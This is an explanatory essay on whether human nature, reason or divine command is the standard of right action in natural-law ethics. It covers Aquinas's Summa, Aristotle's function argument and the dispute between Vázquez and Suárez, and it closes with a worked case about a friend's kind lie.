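# Human nature as the standard of right action in natural-law ethics

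## What it means to call something the standard of right action

Natural-law ethics is a family of moral theories in which acts are right or wrong depending on whether they fit human nature, so the basic moral rules apply to everyone, whatever the local laws and customs. The idea has Greek roots. Aristotle distinguished what is just by nature from what is just only by law, and Stephen Pope, in *Reason and Natural Law*, credits the Roman statesman Cicero with the first explicit claim that a "natural law" binds all people, not only Roman citizens.

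Later writers mostly argue with the version developed by Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican friar who wrote the *Summa Theologiae*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) takes his theory as the central case and classes other theories by how much they share with it. The *Summa* is divided into numbered questions, and each question into articles. An article lists objections, gives Aquinas's answer, and then replies to each objection. Some of the most important lines are in the replies. The reference "I-II 71.6" means question 71, article 6, in the first half of the second part.

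A standard of right action is whatever acts have to match in order to be right. People use the term to answer several different questions. Suppose a shopkeeper sells 900 grams of flour as a kilo. One question is what makes the sale wrong, and the answer is presumably that the buyer does not get what she paid for. Another is how anybody knows that it is wrong, which might be through ordinary reasoning, upbringing, or scripture. A third is why the shopkeeper is bound to stop, given that nobody has noticed and the money is useful. An answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. For example, someone can be certain that cheating is wrong without being able to explain why. Several major figures, including the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez, held that human nature fixes at least part of what morality requires, while morality's binding force comes from a divine command.

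Measures also differ in whether they only indicate a fact or help make it true. A thermometer shows that a patient has a fever but doesn't cause it, while the rules of chess both show that a move is illegal and make it illegal. A philosopher who calls human nature "the standard" could mean either that it shows which actions are right or that it also makes them right.

### Proximate and ultimate standards

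The vocabulary of nearer and further standards comes from I-II 71.6, where Aquinas defends Augustine's definition of sin as a word, deed or desire contrary to the eternal law. The English text used here is *Whether sin is fittingly defined as a word, deed, or desire*, from the Christian Classics Ethereal Library. Aquinas argues that a sin is a bad human act. An act is human because it is voluntary, and it is bad because it lacks conformity with its due measure. Conformity always depends on some rule, and the human will has two. The nearer rule, which is "proximate and homogeneous", is human reason. The first rule is the eternal law, which Aquinas describes as God's reason, so to speak.

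A *proximate standard* is the nearest measure by which a human being can tell right acts from wrong ones. Older texts also call it the proximate norm, rule or criterion. An *ultimate standard* is whatever gives the proximate one its authority. For Aquinas, failing to conform to the proximate standard is what makes an act bad, not only a sign that it is bad.

In I-II 19.3, CCEL's *Whether the goodness of the will depends on reason?*, Aquinas argues that the will's goodness depends on reason, rather than on desire or feeling, because a will is good or bad according to its object, and it can only pursue what reason has first presented to it as good. He contrasts the will with sensitive appetite, the kind of desire that perception sets off, which aims at particular goods, such as the loaf a hungry man smells. The will can aim at good in general, which only reason can grasp. One objection cites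 Aristotle for the opposite order, on which practical thinking is sound only when it agrees with right desire. Aquinas accepts this for reasoning about means, but adds that desiring the right end already presupposes that reason has apprehended that end correctly.

The next article, 19.4 (CCEL's *Whether the goodness of the will depends on the eternal law?*), explains where reason gets this position. The argument relies on the principle that when a second cause acts only in virtue of a first, the effect depends more on the first. Human reason is the rule of the will only because of the eternal law, so the will's goodness depends on the eternal law "much more than on human reason". Similarly, a market inspector tests a shopkeeper's scales against a brass kilogram without ever handling the national standard, but the brass weight has authority only because it agrees with that standard.

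A modern reader might well raise the objections in 19.4. The first is that a thing can have only one measure, so there cannot be two. Aquinas replies that it cannot have several proximate measures, but it can have several measures if one is subordinate to another. The second is that a measure must be of the same kind as what it measures, as a length measures a length, and God's mind is hardly of the same kind as a human choice. He says this requirement applies to proximate measures and not to remote ones, which explains the word "homogeneous" in 71.6. The last and most awkward objection is that nobody can use a measure that nobody knows. He grants that the eternal law as it exists in God's mind is unknown to us, but says that it becomes known in part, through natural reason, which is its image, or through revelation. Question 93 of the same part of the *Summa* compares this to knowing the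 sun by its light without seeing the sun itself.

In I-II 71.2, part of New Advent's *Question 71. Vice and sin considered in themselves*, Aquinas comes close to treating human reason and the eternal law as standards that always lead to the same judgment, so that the choice between them is a matter of emphasis. He writes that the eternal law is to the order of human reason as an art is to the work it produces, so going against one amounts to going against the other. In 71.6 he qualifies the point. He says that the moral philosopher considers sin as contrary to reason, while the theologian considers it as an offence against God, and that Augustine was right to prefer the theologian's wording because the eternal law also directs people in matters that surpass reason, such as faith. The most natural way to combine the two passages is to say that whatever offends against reason offends against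 the eternal law, but that the eternal law also covers matters unaided reason cannot reach.

In another reply, at I-II 91.3 (in the modern translation *The Different Kinds of Law*), Aquinas says that human reason is not a rule "in its own right" and that the general rules are principles nature has instilled in it. One may therefore wonder whether the proximate standard is the power that judges or the nature that equips it to judge, and later writers make use of this uncertainty.

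### Nature, completion and function

Modern readers can misunderstand "nature" here because, as Pope points out, they tend to mean by it what occurs with some frequency under natural conditions. When the ancients recommended living according to nature, they meant living according to what is best in human beings. Aquinas adopted Aristotle's definition of a nature as an inner source of a thing's movement and rest. On this view, Pope explains, a being's nature is what that being is when fully developed, and its end, or *telos*, shows what that nature is. For example, an acorn has the nature of an oak even though most acorns rot.

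In 71.2, Aquinas considers an objection that relies on the statistical sense of "nature". The objector argues that what is contrary to a nature is not found in most of the things that have it, so vice cannot be contrary to human nature, since most people have vices. Aquinas accepts that most people have vices but rejects the conclusion. He replies that human beings have a "twofold nature", rational and sensitive, and come to acts of reason through the senses. More people follow the inclinations of sense than go on to follow reason, just as more people start a task than finish it. He therefore could not learn what accords with human nature by surveying how people behave.

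On the Aristotelian view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ascribes to Aquinas and to most of the tradition, the good of a thing is what completes or perfects a thing of its kind, so what is good for an oak, a dog or a human being depends on what each of them is. Some natural-law writers defend one of two rival accounts. Thomas Hobbes held that good is whatever people desire, and that human beings are similar enough in constitution to share one central desire, which is to avoid violent death. Platonists hold that knowledge or beauty is good regardless of human nature, which only determines how much of it people can attain. Of the three accounts, only the Aristotelian one defines human good by human nature. It can therefore explain why a person who wants nothing but drink is wrong about what is good for him, without appealing to any good outside human life.

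That still leaves open what completes a human being. The best-known answer is the *function argument* in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle, in *From Aristotle’s Nicomachean Ethics*, a selection in W. D. Ross's translation, has by then established that people do things for the sake of ends and that the chief end must be one they choose always for itself and never for something further. Everybody calls this end happiness. He admits that this is close to a platitude, and to say more he asks what a human being's function is. The steps are these:

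1. For anything that has a function or characteristic activity, its good lies in that function. A good flute-player is one who plays the flute well.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do the eye, the hand and the foot; it would be odd if man alone had none.
3. The function must be peculiar to human beings. This excludes nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which the horse and the ox share. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason.
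4. A thing and a good thing of the same sort have the same kind of function. The lyre-player plays the lyre, and the good lyre-player plays it well.
5. To perform an activity well is to perform it in accordance with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete. Aristotle adds that this takes a complete life, since a single good day does not make anyone happy.

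The second step is the weakest as it stands. Aristotle offers it as a pair of rhetorical questions, and the comparisons in them are open to doubt. A carpenter has a function because people want houses and tables, and an eye has one because it serves an animal, but it is not obvious what a whole human being would serve in the same sense. A defender can reply that "function" here means only the characteristic activity of a kind of thing, which need not serve anything. A different objection to the third step is that an activity's being peculiar to a species does not show that the species' good consists in it, and human beings also eat, grow and see. Aristotle says only that these activities do not mark out a life as a human one, not that they are worthless, and a critic may fairly ask how much this more modest claim can support.

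Aristotle says that a part of the soul can "have" reason either by possessing it and thinking or by obeying it. Desires that obey reason therefore fall inside the human function, and only the life of growth and bare perception falls outside. The good he is looking for also has to suffice for someone living with parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, rather than for a solitary person, "since man is born for citizenship".

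It is uncertain how far Aquinas relied on the function argument. He explained it in his commentary on Aristotle, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas’ Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*, it has no prominent place in the works where he sets out his own account of morality. The *Summa* also describes the happiness that a virtuous life brings as imperfect and incomplete. Readers who treat the function argument as the foundation of Aquinas's ethics probably give it more weight than he did.

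### Law, eternal law and natural law

The account so far does not explain why anyone should speak of *law*. A plant has a nature and a good, but nobody says that a wilting plant has broken a rule. Aquinas defines law in the four articles of I-II 90 (New Advent, *Question 90. The essence of law*). Law is a rule and measure of acts, and since reason directs acts to their ends, law must be a work of reason. In his view, a ruler's will that follows no rule of reason is closer to lawlessness than to law. Law also aims at the common good, because the last end of human life is happiness and each person is part of a community, so only the whole people, or someone who has care of them, can make it. The lawgiver must also make the law known to the people it governs before it can bind them. I-II 90.4 therefore defines law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made by whoever has care of the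 community, and promulgated.

Aquinas derives the *eternal law* by applying this definition to the universe. He believes he has already shown that God governs all things by reason. If so, God's plan for governing them has the character of law, and because God's thought does not begin in time, the law is eternal. An objector in 91.1 asks whom God could have imposed a law on when nothing else existed. Aquinas answers that God already knew and ordered the things that were to come.

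Law can be in the one who rules or in the thing ruled, where it is a tendency that the rule has produced. Every creature has the eternal law in it in the second way, as inclinations to its proper acts and ends. According to I-II 91.2 (CCEL, *Whether there is in us a natural law?*), rational creatures also take part in providence itself, because they provide for themselves and for others. *Natural law* is "the rational creature's participation of the eternal law". An animal shares in the eternal law too, but Aquinas calls its share "law" only by way of likeness, since the animal does not share in it through understanding. He says that God promulgated the natural law by putting it into human minds, so that people know it naturally.

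This knowledge is fairly general. According to 91.3, people naturally grasp certain common principles, but rulings on particular cases take further work, so two honest people who share the principles may still disagree about a contract or a war. Passion and bad dispositions can also block that work.

Aquinas gives two reasons why the precepts of natural law are binding. The first is that they point to what is good for beings with a human nature, which the Stanford entry on natural law takes to be enough to give any human being a reason to act on them. The second is that they come from a lawgiver. A commentary on this part of the *Summa*, the *Treatise on Sin and Vice*, notes that an ethics of reaching one's end and an ethics of obeying a law necessarily go together here, because a loving God makes laws that lead those who obey them to the happiness their nature defines. A believer can therefore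 rely on both sources of authority together, but someone who keeps the account of human nature and drops the lawgiver has only the first, and has to show that it is enough to make the precepts binding.

### The first precept and the three groups of inclinations

The most closely studied passage in the tradition is I-II 94.2, in CCEL's *Whether the natural law contains several precepts, or only one?*. Aquinas begins with knowledge in general. Some propositions are self-evident because the predicate is contained in the notion of the subject, though not everyone will recognize them as such. For example, "man is a rational being" is self-evident in itself, but not to someone who does not know what a man is. Others, such as that every whole is greater than its part, are evident to everyone because everyone knows the terms.

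Theoretical reasoning rests on the principle that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at the same time. This principle is based on the notions of being and not-being, since being is the first thing the mind grasps. Similarly, the first thing grasped by practical reason, which is directed to action, is good, because every agent acts for an end that looks good to it in some way. The first precept is therefore that "good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided." All the other precepts rest on this one, and whatever practical reason naturally apprehends as a human good falls under them.

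Aquinas gives the precept some content by appealing to natural inclinations, the tendencies human beings have by nature. He says that reason naturally grasps as good everything people have such an inclination toward, and that the order of the precepts follows the order of the inclinations. He divides the inclinations into three groups.

| Human beings share the inclination with | What it aims at | What belongs to natural law because of it |
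|---|---|---|
| all substances | keeping themselves in being | preserving human life and warding off threats to it |
| other animals | sexual union, bringing up offspring | "what nature has taught to all animals" |
| no other animal | knowing the truth about God, living in society | shunning ignorance, not offending the people one lives with |

Aquinas gives these goods as examples and never says the list is complete. He also leaves it unclear, at least to later readers, whether reason discovers the goods by studying human nature or grasps them directly, prompted by the inclinations. That question has divided the field since the American philosopher Germain Grisez wrote his commentary on the article.

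An objection in the same article concerns the standard itself. Human nature is one as a whole but has many parts. The objector argues that if natural law follows the whole, it should have only one precept. If it follows the parts, it should have many, and even the inclinations of the concupiscible appetite, the power behind desires for food and sex, would belong to it, which the objector plainly regards as absurd. Aquinas replies that the inclinations of every part of human nature do belong to natural law "in so far as they are ruled by reason", and that all of them come under the one first precept.

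### Three things "according to nature" can mean

By now the phrase "act according to nature" has picked up at least three meanings, and Aquinas's own words give some support to each.

Calling human nature the standard of right action can mean *follow reason*, in the wording of 71.6, where human reason is the proximate rule. On this reading, the standard is reason's correct judgement about what to do, which the tradition calls right reason.

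It can also mean *follow your rational nature*, that is, act as befits a being able to understand and choose. In 71.2 Aquinas argues that a thing's nature is chiefly the form that makes it the kind of thing it is, that in human beings this form is the rational soul, and that whatever is against the order of reason is therefore against human nature as human. Later writers sometimes move from "reason" to "rational nature" without comment. The encyclopedia article *Sin (Theology of)*, for example, gives "man's rational nature" as the philosophical standard, where the corresponding passage in Aquinas has human reason. If reason is the standard, an act is wrong because sound judgement rejects it, whereas if rational nature is the standard, sound judgement rejects the act because it already fails to fit what a human being is.

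Or it can mean *follow everything that belongs to a human being*: the body and its needs, emotions, family and civic ties, along with reason. The three groups of inclinations in 94.2 and Aristotle's remark about citizenship both suggest this.

The three readings often give the same verdict for different reasons. On the first, getting blind drunk is wrong because it is contrary to right reason. On the second, it is wrong because the drinker disables the capacity that makes him human. On the third, the effects on his liver, his temper and his children also count. It is harder to judge a father who feeds, clothes and teaches his son without fault, from a correct judgement about what he owes him, but feels nothing for the boy. If the standard is the whole human being, the father seems to fall short of it. If the standard is reason, one would first have to show that reason requires affection.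 Aquinas's reply about the parts of human nature can support either side, depending on whether the reader stresses *every part* or *ruled by reason*.

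## The case for human rational nature as the proximate standard

Aquinas supplied most of the premises for treating rational nature as the proximate standard, although his readers disagree about whether he would have accepted that conclusion in those words. Suárez and his fellow Spanish Jesuit Gabriel Vázquez developed the position around 1600. Both held that lying and theft are bad because they conflict with rational nature, but they disagreed about whether that conflict is enough to make a law against such acts.

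### The argument in steps

The material comes from two articles of the *Summa*. In I-II 18.5, Aquinas asks whether some acts are good or bad in their kind, because of what the person does and not only because of the motive. In 71.2 he asks whether vice is contrary to nature. Together they give the following argument:

1. What is good for a thing is what suits its form, which is whatever makes it the kind of thing it is. What is bad for it goes against the order of that form (18.5).
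2. A thing's nature is chiefly this form (71.2).
3. The form that makes human beings human is the rational soul (71.2).
4. So whatever accords with the order of reason accords with human nature as human, and whatever is contrary to the order of reason is contrary to human nature (71.2).
5. Moral good and bad belong only to acts that proceed from reason and will, and such acts take their moral kind from their object, that is, from what the person chooses to do, as reason assesses it (18.5).
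6. So an act is good in its kind when its object suits a rational nature as such, and bad in its kind when its object clashes with one.

Step 1 is the Aristotelian view that a thing's good is what completes it as the kind of thing it is. Aquinas adds that agreeing or disagreeing with nature can make things differ in kind, since a living body and a corpse do not belong to the same species. He thinks that good and bad acts likewise differ in kind when compared with reason.

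The comparison has to be with reason because a good act and a bad one may be physically the same. Aquinas's example is sex within marriage and adultery. He accepts that these do not differ in kind "as compared to the generative power", since they have the same natural effect, but says they do differ in kind as compared to reason (18.5, Latin and English text at aquinas.cc). Similarly, he says circumstances turn a good act into a bad one only by being repugnant to reason. Photographing a stranger is usually harmless, for example, but photographing one in a changing room is not. On Aquinas's account, the place matters because photographing someone there is repugnant to reason.

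Without step 5, the argument would falsely imply that a person who eats a poisonous mushroom by mistake has done wrong, because the mushroom is unsuited to human nature. The commentary in the *Treatise on Sin and Vice* summarizes 71.2 by saying that a vice disposes someone to act against what perfects his nature, and that he is therefore open to blame. This inference also requires step 5, since a stunted oak falls short of its nature without being open to blame.

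The argument depends most on step 4, which does not follow from the first three steps alone. For Aquinas, the rational soul is the single form of the whole living human being. It makes the body alive and able to digest and see, and it also makes thinking possible. If good is whatever suits that form, then sleep and food are good too. Yet Aquinas goes straight from the form to "the order of reason", in New Advent's wording. He needs a further premise, that the capacity that distinguishes a kind should also govern everything else in it. This is not true of kinds in general. Flight distinguishes bats from other mammals, but it would be strange to conclude that a bat's good consists in flying, or that flying should regulate how it feeds its young.

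A defender can say that reason differs from flight because it directs a human being's other powers. People can ask whether to eat, sleep, or give way to anger, and they act on the answer, so reason already directs whatever they do on purpose. I-II 18.5 supports this defence, since Aquinas ties moral acts to reason there because they proceed from it. But the defence now relies on reason's directing role rather than on its being peculiar to human beings. If dolphins turned out to deliberate, human beings would still have to govern themselves by reason. The argument therefore depends less than it seems to on the premise about what specifies human nature. The next section takes up the critics' further objection that a standard resting on this one power is too narrow for a creature with a body and feelings.

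### Vázquez: nature comes before any command or judgement

Vázquez (1549–1604) taught at Alcalá and Rome and wrote a long commentary on the *Summa*. His main treatment of law is disputation 150 of the commentary on the first half of the second part. Faraco's *La noción de ley de Gabriel Vázquez de Belmonte* (2021) describes the disputation as four chapters intended to set out Vázquez's own view. Cruz Cruz's *La esencia humana como regla autónoma del obrar moral, según Vázquez* (2013) explains that Vázquez distinguished a primary natural law from a secondary one. The primary natural law is rational nature itself, which is properly a rule or measure. The secondary is reason's judgement about particular acts, which is properly law.

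His argument for putting nature first appears in the Latin passages that Cruz Cruz quotes in a companion article, *La estructura intencional de la ley natural, según Vázquez (s. XVI)* (2013). It goes roughly like this:

1. To call an act good or bad, just or unjust, is to compare it with some rule.
2. Some acts, such as perjury, are bad before anyone has commanded, willed or even judged anything about them, and "anyone" includes God.
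3. So there is a rule that comes before every command, act of will and judgement.
4. Only rational nature can be this rule.

The second premise depends on Vázquez's view of essences. He held that God knows a human being to be possible because it is possible, not the other way round, just as an eye sees colours that are already there. God decides whether human beings exist, but not what it is to be one. Vázquez took part of this from the Dominican theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who said that God could keep a particular man from ever laughing but could not take away his ability to laugh. On this view, perjury and theft disagree with human nature as heat disagrees with cold, and no decree is needed to make them disagree. Vázquez also argued that if acts were bad only because God forbids them, God could have arranged for none of them to be bad.

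Aquinas had traced the authority of human reason to the eternal law, and Vázquez agreed that the judgement of reason derives from it. But according to Cruz Cruz, Vázquez denied that rational nature derives from the eternal law if "eternal law" means an idea or judgement in God's mind, because that nature is free from contradiction without God having to judge that it is. He allowed that natural law comes in some way from the eternal law if it means God's own essence, which precedes everything else. On this view, God causes human beings to exist but does not legislate the natural law. Cruz Cruz comments that one could almost say God himself keeps the natural law, if the expression were not so strange in theology.

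It also follows that God cannot grant exemptions from the natural law, since only a legislator can suspend a law. But in the Bible God orders Abraham to kill his son Isaac, which seems to be such an exemption. Vázquez replies that the commandment forbids only killing without a lawful ground, and that an order from the lord of life and death supplies one, so the precept is unchanged and does not cover this killing. The reply is consistent, but it lets a divine order determine what kind of act Abraham is about to perform, which is a large concession for someone who wants wrongness to be independent of commands.

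The final step of the argument is the most open to doubt. Even if some rule precedes every command and judgement, it need not be the nature of the person acting. Theft seems to be wrong mainly because of what it does to the owner, so the rule might lie in the owner's claim to his things or in the relation between the owner and the thief. Vázquez could answer that the owner has the same rational nature and that a rational being lives among others, so the owner's claim is part of what the thief's nature has to fit. "Fits rational nature" would then mean something like "fits a world containing other rational beings", which is a broader standard than the phrase first suggests.

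### Suárez: nature does not give orders

Suárez accepted part of this view, although he is known as Vázquez's opponent. His criticism is in book 2, chapter 5 of his treatise on laws, *De legibus*, and Baciero Ruiz quotes the relevant Latin in *La ley moral natural según Suárez*. There Suárez agrees with Vázquez that acts are good or bad in themselves and that rational nature is the foundation of this, but he denies that being the foundation makes it a law. He argues that rational nature, considered simply as an essence, does not command anything, show anyone what is good, or give guidance, so it is law only metaphorically.

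He then concludes by elimination that the natural law is in human reason. He says it exists in human beings because it is created and so cannot be in God. It is written in the heart, not on stone tablets. It is not immediately in human nature, for the reason just given, or in the human will, because it binds the will and does not depend on it. In chapter 5 he therefore calls reason the proximate rule of human actions. He compares the light of reason to a written statute, which records the lawgiver's decision even when nobody is reading it.

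In the next chapter, *De Legibus, book 2, chap. 6*, translated by Alfred Freddoso, Suárez argues that reason's judgement is not sufficient either. He tries to find a middle way between two opposed views. He attributes to the fourteenth-century theologian Gregory of Rimini and several others the view that the natural law indicates what is good or bad but prescribes nothing. He attributes to William of Ockham the view that acts are bad only because God forbids them.

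Suárez argues, against Gregory's side, that a person can know an act is bad without yet being under a law. A teacher who points out that something is wrong does not legislate for the class. An equal or an inferior could make the same judgement, but neither has the power to bind anyone. If a correct judgement were enough to make a law, God would also be subject to a natural law, because he too judges that lying is bad. Suárez thinks that moving another person to act requires a will, so a law in the strict sense needs a superior who wills that others be bound. He argues from providence that God wills this. A perfect ruler of rational creatures would forbid what is bad for them and prescribe what is good, and Suárez thinks God is such a ruler. When human reason shows that lying is bad, it is therefore also a sufficient sign that God forbids it, without a separate announcement.

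Suárez sees that Vázquez's supporters could treat this as a quarrel over a word, conceding that natural law is not "law" in the strict sense and keeping everything else. Vázquez had already gone some way toward this. He preferred *ius* (right) to *lex* (law) because he derived *lex* from words for reading or choosing, and natural law is neither read from a page nor chosen. But he still said that natural law behaves like something that orders and forbids, since once human nature is given, it follows at once that violating it is a fault. Suárez answers the verbal objection by quoting Augustine, Ambrose and Paul to show that every sin is disobedience to a superior. This theological answer will persuade only people who accept those authorities. His argument from providence is more philosophical, though it also assumes that God exists and governs.

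In chapter 6, Suárez says that an act "is not evil because it is judged to be evil" but is truly judged evil because it is evil, and that the judgement is therefore not a standard of badness or goodness. This seems to conflict with his description of reason as the proximate rule in chapter 5. The most likely reconciliation is that reason is the rule people act by, while agreement with rational nature is what makes an act good. On this reading, reason detects whether an act is good or bad but does not make it so. Aquinas seems to give reason a larger role, since for him failing to conform to it is part of what makes an act bad.

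### Would lying be wrong if God had not forbidden it?

This question separates the positions more clearly than their definitions do. Suárez discusses it at length, with lying as his usual example.

| | What makes lying bad | If God had not forbidden lying |
|---|---|---|
| Ockham, as Suárez reports him | God forbids it | It would not be bad |
| Gregory of Rimini, as Suárez reports him | It is bad in itself, and reason shows this | It would be bad, even if God did not exist |
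| Vázquez | It clashes with rational nature | It would be bad |
| Suárez | It clashes with rational nature, and God's prohibition adds a further badness | It would be bad, a sin and a fault, but not a transgression of God's law |

Cruz Cruz points out that Vázquez does not go as far as Gregory. Vázquez says that essences would be what they are even if God did not know them, but not that they would be so if God did not exist. His position makes wrongness independent of God's commands, but he does not claim that it is independent of God.

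Ockham's account is more careful than the summary suggests, though it looks implausible when the example is hatred of God or murder. In a passage that Cruz Cruz quotes, Ockham says that words such as "theft" and "adultery" name acts and also imply that the agent is obliged to do the opposite. If God commanded the same outward act, it would no longer be called theft. Ockham can therefore say that theft is always wrong, but only because of how the word is used. Suárez and Vázquez both want the act itself to be wrong. Suárez argues from the common view among theologians that God forbids some things because they are bad. In that case, the prohibition cannot be the first reason for their badness, because an effect cannot explain its own cause.

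Suárez considers several ways of avoiding the question before he answers it. The Dominican Bartolomé de Medina had said that the hypothesis of a lie that no law forbids is contradictory, because the lie would be a sin, being against nature, and also not a sin, since no law prohibited it. Suárez replies that this assumes what it has to prove, that nothing can be a sin without a prohibition. Others had conceded that the lie would be bad but denied that it would be a sin, or conceded that it would be a sin but denied that it would be a fault. Suárez thinks that neither distinction is consistent with Aquinas, for whom an act is a sin if it departs from its proper end, and a free act is one for which the agent is answerable.

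For Suárez, a lie that God had not forbidden would still be bad, sinful and blameworthy, but it would lack a special badness in relation to God, the "virtual contempt" involved in breaking a lawgiver's law. He connects this to Aquinas's distinction between the philosopher's and the theologian's view of sin. He also thinks such a case could never arise. God did not have to create anyone, but once he decided to create beings who can understand and choose, he had to forbid them what is bad in itself. Suárez compares this to a promise, which a person need not make but must keep once it is made.

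It is hard to say whether Suárez or Vázquez has the stronger argument. Suárez can explain why lying is not wrong merely by decree and why a liar also wrongs God, both of which most believers want to say. Vázquez can reasonably reply that Suárez has conceded the main point. If a lie is already a fault that counts against the liar before God forbids it, then rational nature is sufficient as a moral standard, and the prohibition adds a relationship with God that matters a great deal to a believer but does not change whether to lie. Suárez would say that without the prohibition the liar is not yet *obliged*, because obligation needs a will. But he also compares the divine command to a vow, which adds one obligation to another, and this comparison seems to imply that an obligation already existed.

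The German philosopher Rainer Specht argued in 1959 that the quarrel between Suárez and Vázquez was still undecided and might be undecidable, so that anyone who joins it has to choose a side. Baciero Ruiz disagrees and thinks Suárez's solution is much more plausible. That seems right about what makes something a *law*, since a rule that nobody lays down is a law only in an extended sense, if at all. But Suárez's account of what makes an act *wrong* is very close to Vázquez's.

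### From the treatises to the textbooks

Catholic textbook writers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries often kept something like Suárez's division, in which an act's fitness to human nature explains why it is good, and God's command explains why anyone is strictly bound to do it. Joseph Rickaby, an English Jesuit, followed this division in his *Moral Philosophy* (1888). He begins with a granite boulder and a small flower growing in a crack in it. Nothing is good or bad for the boulder, because it is not developing into anything. The flower needs light, moisture and soil, so some things are good for it and others bad. The same is true of human beings, except that they can understand what they need and choose whether to pursue it. Rickaby then explains in a separate section how what is good becomes a duty, and there he introduces God as lawgiver. The flower helps illustrate step 1 of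 the argument but doesn't help much with step 4, since no part of a flower has the function of governing the rest.

The textbooks differ on what the standard is. Victor Cathrein, a Swiss Jesuit whose *Moralphilosophie* appeared in the early 1890s, takes it to be rational human nature as such, a phrase close to those of Vázquez and Suárez. *Right and Reason* (1953), by the American Jesuit Austin Fagothey, defines it as human nature with all its parts and relations, which scholastic writers call "human nature adequately considered." The Dominican Léonard Lehu defended right reason as the standard and argued that Aquinas held the same view.

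Cathrein's phrase and Fagothey's are closer in meaning than they appear. The scholastics defined a human being as a rational animal, and a writer who appeals to "rational nature" usually means the whole animal. Cruz Cruz reads even Vázquez this way, describing his natural law as the basic demands of a human nature that is both biological and rational. But Vázquez himself wrote, in Latin, that the first natural law is rational nature "insofar as it is rational", and that qualification may leave little room for biology. The difference affects what the standard can condemn. A writer who means the whole rational animal can appeal directly to the body's needs, while one who means nature only as rational must first show that neglecting those needs offends against reason.

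### Whether Aquinas's standard is reason or rational nature

In 1879 Pope Leo XIII's encyclical *Aeterni Patris* urged Catholic teachers to return to Aquinas. This made it important whether the standard in the Jesuit textbooks was the one Aquinas had taught. The dispute peaked around 1930. Edmund Elter, a Jesuit, defended human nature as the standard in a 1927 article on Aquinas's norm of morality in the Roman journal *Gregorianum*. Lehu replied in 1930 with a book whose French title means "Reason, the rule of morality according to St Thomas".

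Most of Aquinas's wording favours Lehu. In 71.6 Aquinas names two rules of the will, and human nature is not one of them. In 19.3 he says that the will's goodness depends on reason. In 18.5 he quotes the early Christian writer known as Dionysius, who says that the human good is to be in accordance with reason, and he adds that a circumstance makes an act bad by being repugnant to reason. If Aquinas had thought that rational nature was the rule and reason only the means of knowing it, these would have been the natural places to say so.

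Elter's side better explains why Aquinas thinks reason has this position. In 18.5 Aquinas explains the quotation from Dionysius by saying that what suits a thing's form is good for it. In 71.2 he again starts from the human form. Both explanations go from nature to reason. And in 91.3 he denies that human reason is a rule in its own right. A fair summary might be that reason is the rule and nature is part of why it is the rule. Neither side would have fully accepted this, but it fits the texts better than either view alone.

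The dispute has practical consequences for how honest mistakes are judged. Suppose a judge in a country where debtors go to prison has thought carefully and concluded that this is just. If the standard is reason, someone who disagrees has to say that the judge's reason is not *right* reason, and then explain what makes reason right. If the explanation is that right reason agrees with human nature, then nature is the standard. Lehu's side therefore needs reason to have its own principles, such as the first precept of 94.2, with which one can correct bad reasoning without first consulting a theory of human nature. If the standard is rational nature, it is independent of the judge's thinking, and he is mistaken if imprisoning debtors conflicts with what human beings are. But someone still has to use reason to determine whether it does.

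The choice of standard also affects method. A moralist who takes nature as the standard will tend to begin by studying human beings and their powers, and then ask which acts suit them. One who takes reason as the standard will begin with the principles people use when they deliberate. Critics of the textbooks, Grisez among them, objected that the first method tries to derive duties from a description. Some recent writers trace the problem back to Suárez. Contreras (2017), in *Suárez, Natural Law and Contemporary Criticism*, reports that they accuse him of a "physicalist" view on which practical reason only discovers the commands already implied by natural inclinations. Contreras thinks that they have misread him and that his account is practical and rational in the same way as the medieval one. Both sides can cite what *De legibus* says about the separate roles of nature and judgement. Suárez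 does say that judgement recognises a badness already in the act, but he also insists that nature by itself neither shows nor directs anything, which fits poorly with a physicalist view.

### Lying to a friend

Suárez uses lying throughout chapter 6 as an example of an act that is bad in itself, but he does not explain how comparing a lie with rational nature shows that it is bad. A case makes the comparison easier to assess. Ana has spent three years writing a novel and asks her friend Ben whether it is ready to send to publishers. Ben found it dull, but he tells her it is wonderful because she looks tired and he is fond of her.

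Ben asserts something he believes to be false so that Ana will believe it. The next question is what in a rational nature this act bears on. Aquinas's answer, in his discussion of lying at II-II 110.3, is that words are naturally signs of what a person thinks, so it is unnatural to use them to signify what one does not think. A second answer is that Ana is also a rational being, who guides herself by what she takes to be true, and Ben has given her a false belief to guide herself by. She may send the book to forty publishers because of it. The third group of inclinations in 94.2, toward truth and toward living in society, covers both answers. The lie disagrees with rational nature in both the speaker and the listener, so by step 6 it is bad in its kind. Ben's kindness makes the lie less seriously wrong than a malicious one, but Aquinas does not think kindness makes it right.

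Ben, or anyone judging him, has to settle several things that the comparison with rational nature does not settle. One is what he has done, which must be correctly described before it can be compared. An actor who says "it's wonderful" on stage isn't lying, and perhaps a guest who says it to every author at a launch party isn't either, because nobody takes it as a report of his opinion. Whether Ben's words were an assertion depends on what Ana was asking and what she could expect from him. The sounds are the same in each case, much as the physical act is the same in Aquinas's example of marriage and adultery.

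It also takes judgement to decide which features of rational nature count. Rational beings use speech to state what they think, but also to comfort one another, to tease and to keep up courage, and Ben's sentence serves one of these purposes rather well. To conclude that the lie is bad, one has to hold that expressing one's thoughts takes priority over the other uses when they conflict. A defender can argue that comfort from a friend who would say the same thing whatever he thought is not worth much. This is a good reason, but it comes from thinking about friendship and trust, and no definition of "rational animal" contains it.

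The argument also has to explain why departing from a natural use would be wrong. Hands are not for walking, but nobody thinks it immoral to walk on them, so something has to distinguish a harmless departure from a wrongful one. The most promising candidate is the harm to Ana, who made plans in reliance on Ben. But if harm alone makes the difference, it may be hard to explain what is wrong with a harmless lie, which most defenders of the standard also want to condemn.

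Even if lying is clearly wrong, Ben still has to decide what to say. Aquinas allows that one may prudently keep back the truth without lying. Ben could say that the opening is slow, ask Ana what she most wants readers to get from the book, or tell her he would rather talk about it tomorrow. Each of these answers might suit a rational nature, so Ben has to choose between them by considering how tired Ana is and how much she wants to know.

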